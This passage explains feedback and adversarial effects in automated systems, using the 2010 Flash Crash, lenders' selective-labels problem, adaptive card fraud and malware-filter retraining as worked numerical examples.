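The events of 6 May 2010 are a measured example of algorithms reacting to one another in a real market. That afternoon, a large fund began selling 75,000 E-mini futures, worth about $4.1 billion. According to a joint report by the CFTC and the SEC, the US share-market regulator, the fund's program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. When other traders bought and sold more, the program sold faster.

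At the height of the crash, high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. They were mostly passing the same contracts back and forth, which increased the volume that the fund's program was following. The price fell by more than 5% in less than five minutes. The exchange then paused trading for five seconds, and the price began to recover.

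The fund finished selling in about 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of the same size had taken more than five hours. If two million contracts normally traded in a day and daily volatility was 1.5%, the square-root law would predict a fall of about 0.3%. A tester who relied on the formula would have missed most of the actual fall.

The reactions of other programs can't explain the whole difference, because markets were already falling that day and Sarao was spoofing. But the fund's program followed a simple fixed rule, and nobody had computed an input to mislead it. A test that attacks one model at a time would not find this kind of failure.

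### Lenders, card thieves and malware filters

A lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. A trading firm doesn't have this problem, because it sees the later price whether or not it trades.

Suppose fraudsters apply for loans as newly self-employed people and never repay. The lender retrains its model, which now predicts that 20% of such applicants will default, and the lender refuses anyone above 12%. The fraudsters then stop applying. Only 8% of the remaining newly self-employed applicants would default, but the lender refuses them all and so never collects the data that would correct its estimate, which leaves the model stable but not optimal. A trading simulation would miss this harm because the harm falls on honest applicants after the attack has ended.

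The lender could find the error by approving 50 of these applicants at random. It would expect four defaults if the true rate were 8% and ten if the model were right, in which case the test would cost it money.

The main problem in card fraud is that a blocked thief tries another method. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) calls this kind of repeated updating a "cat-and-mouse game". Suppose that thieves attempt $100,000 of payments a month with one method, and half succeed. The bank retrains its model and cuts the success rate to 10%. A test that repeats the old attack would predict that monthly losses fall from $50,000 to $10,000. But if half the thieves switch to a method that works 40% of the time, the bank still loses $25,000 a month.

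A trading simulation with a fixed attacker would understate this risk. In the study by Wang and colleagues, for example, the ordinary traders could change strategy when the spoofer arrived, but the spoofer could not change its own. Carrying price impact over from the simulation to a test of payment fraud would understate the risk further. When 100 traders buy the same share, they raise its price for one another, whereas 100 stolen payments of $200 are still worth $20,000.

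The effect of retraining a malware filter depends on who labels the files. Suppose attackers send 10,000 altered malicious files and the filter lets 1,000 through. If the operator retrains the filter on its own decisions, those 1,000 files are labelled harmless, and the next version may accept more like them. If analysts and users instead identify 900 of them as malicious, the next version will probably block most copies of the same attack.

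A trading simulation that never retrains the victim would therefore overstate how long one attack keeps working against a well-run filter. Daily retraining had a similar benefit for the intrusion detector that elShehaby and Matrawy tested. The simulation would also miss the danger of wrong labels, because a trading model's labels come from later market prices. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* notes that fresh or accumulated real data can stabilise models that learn from their own output. For a filter, such data would be files that someone has checked independently, including some that the filter accepted.
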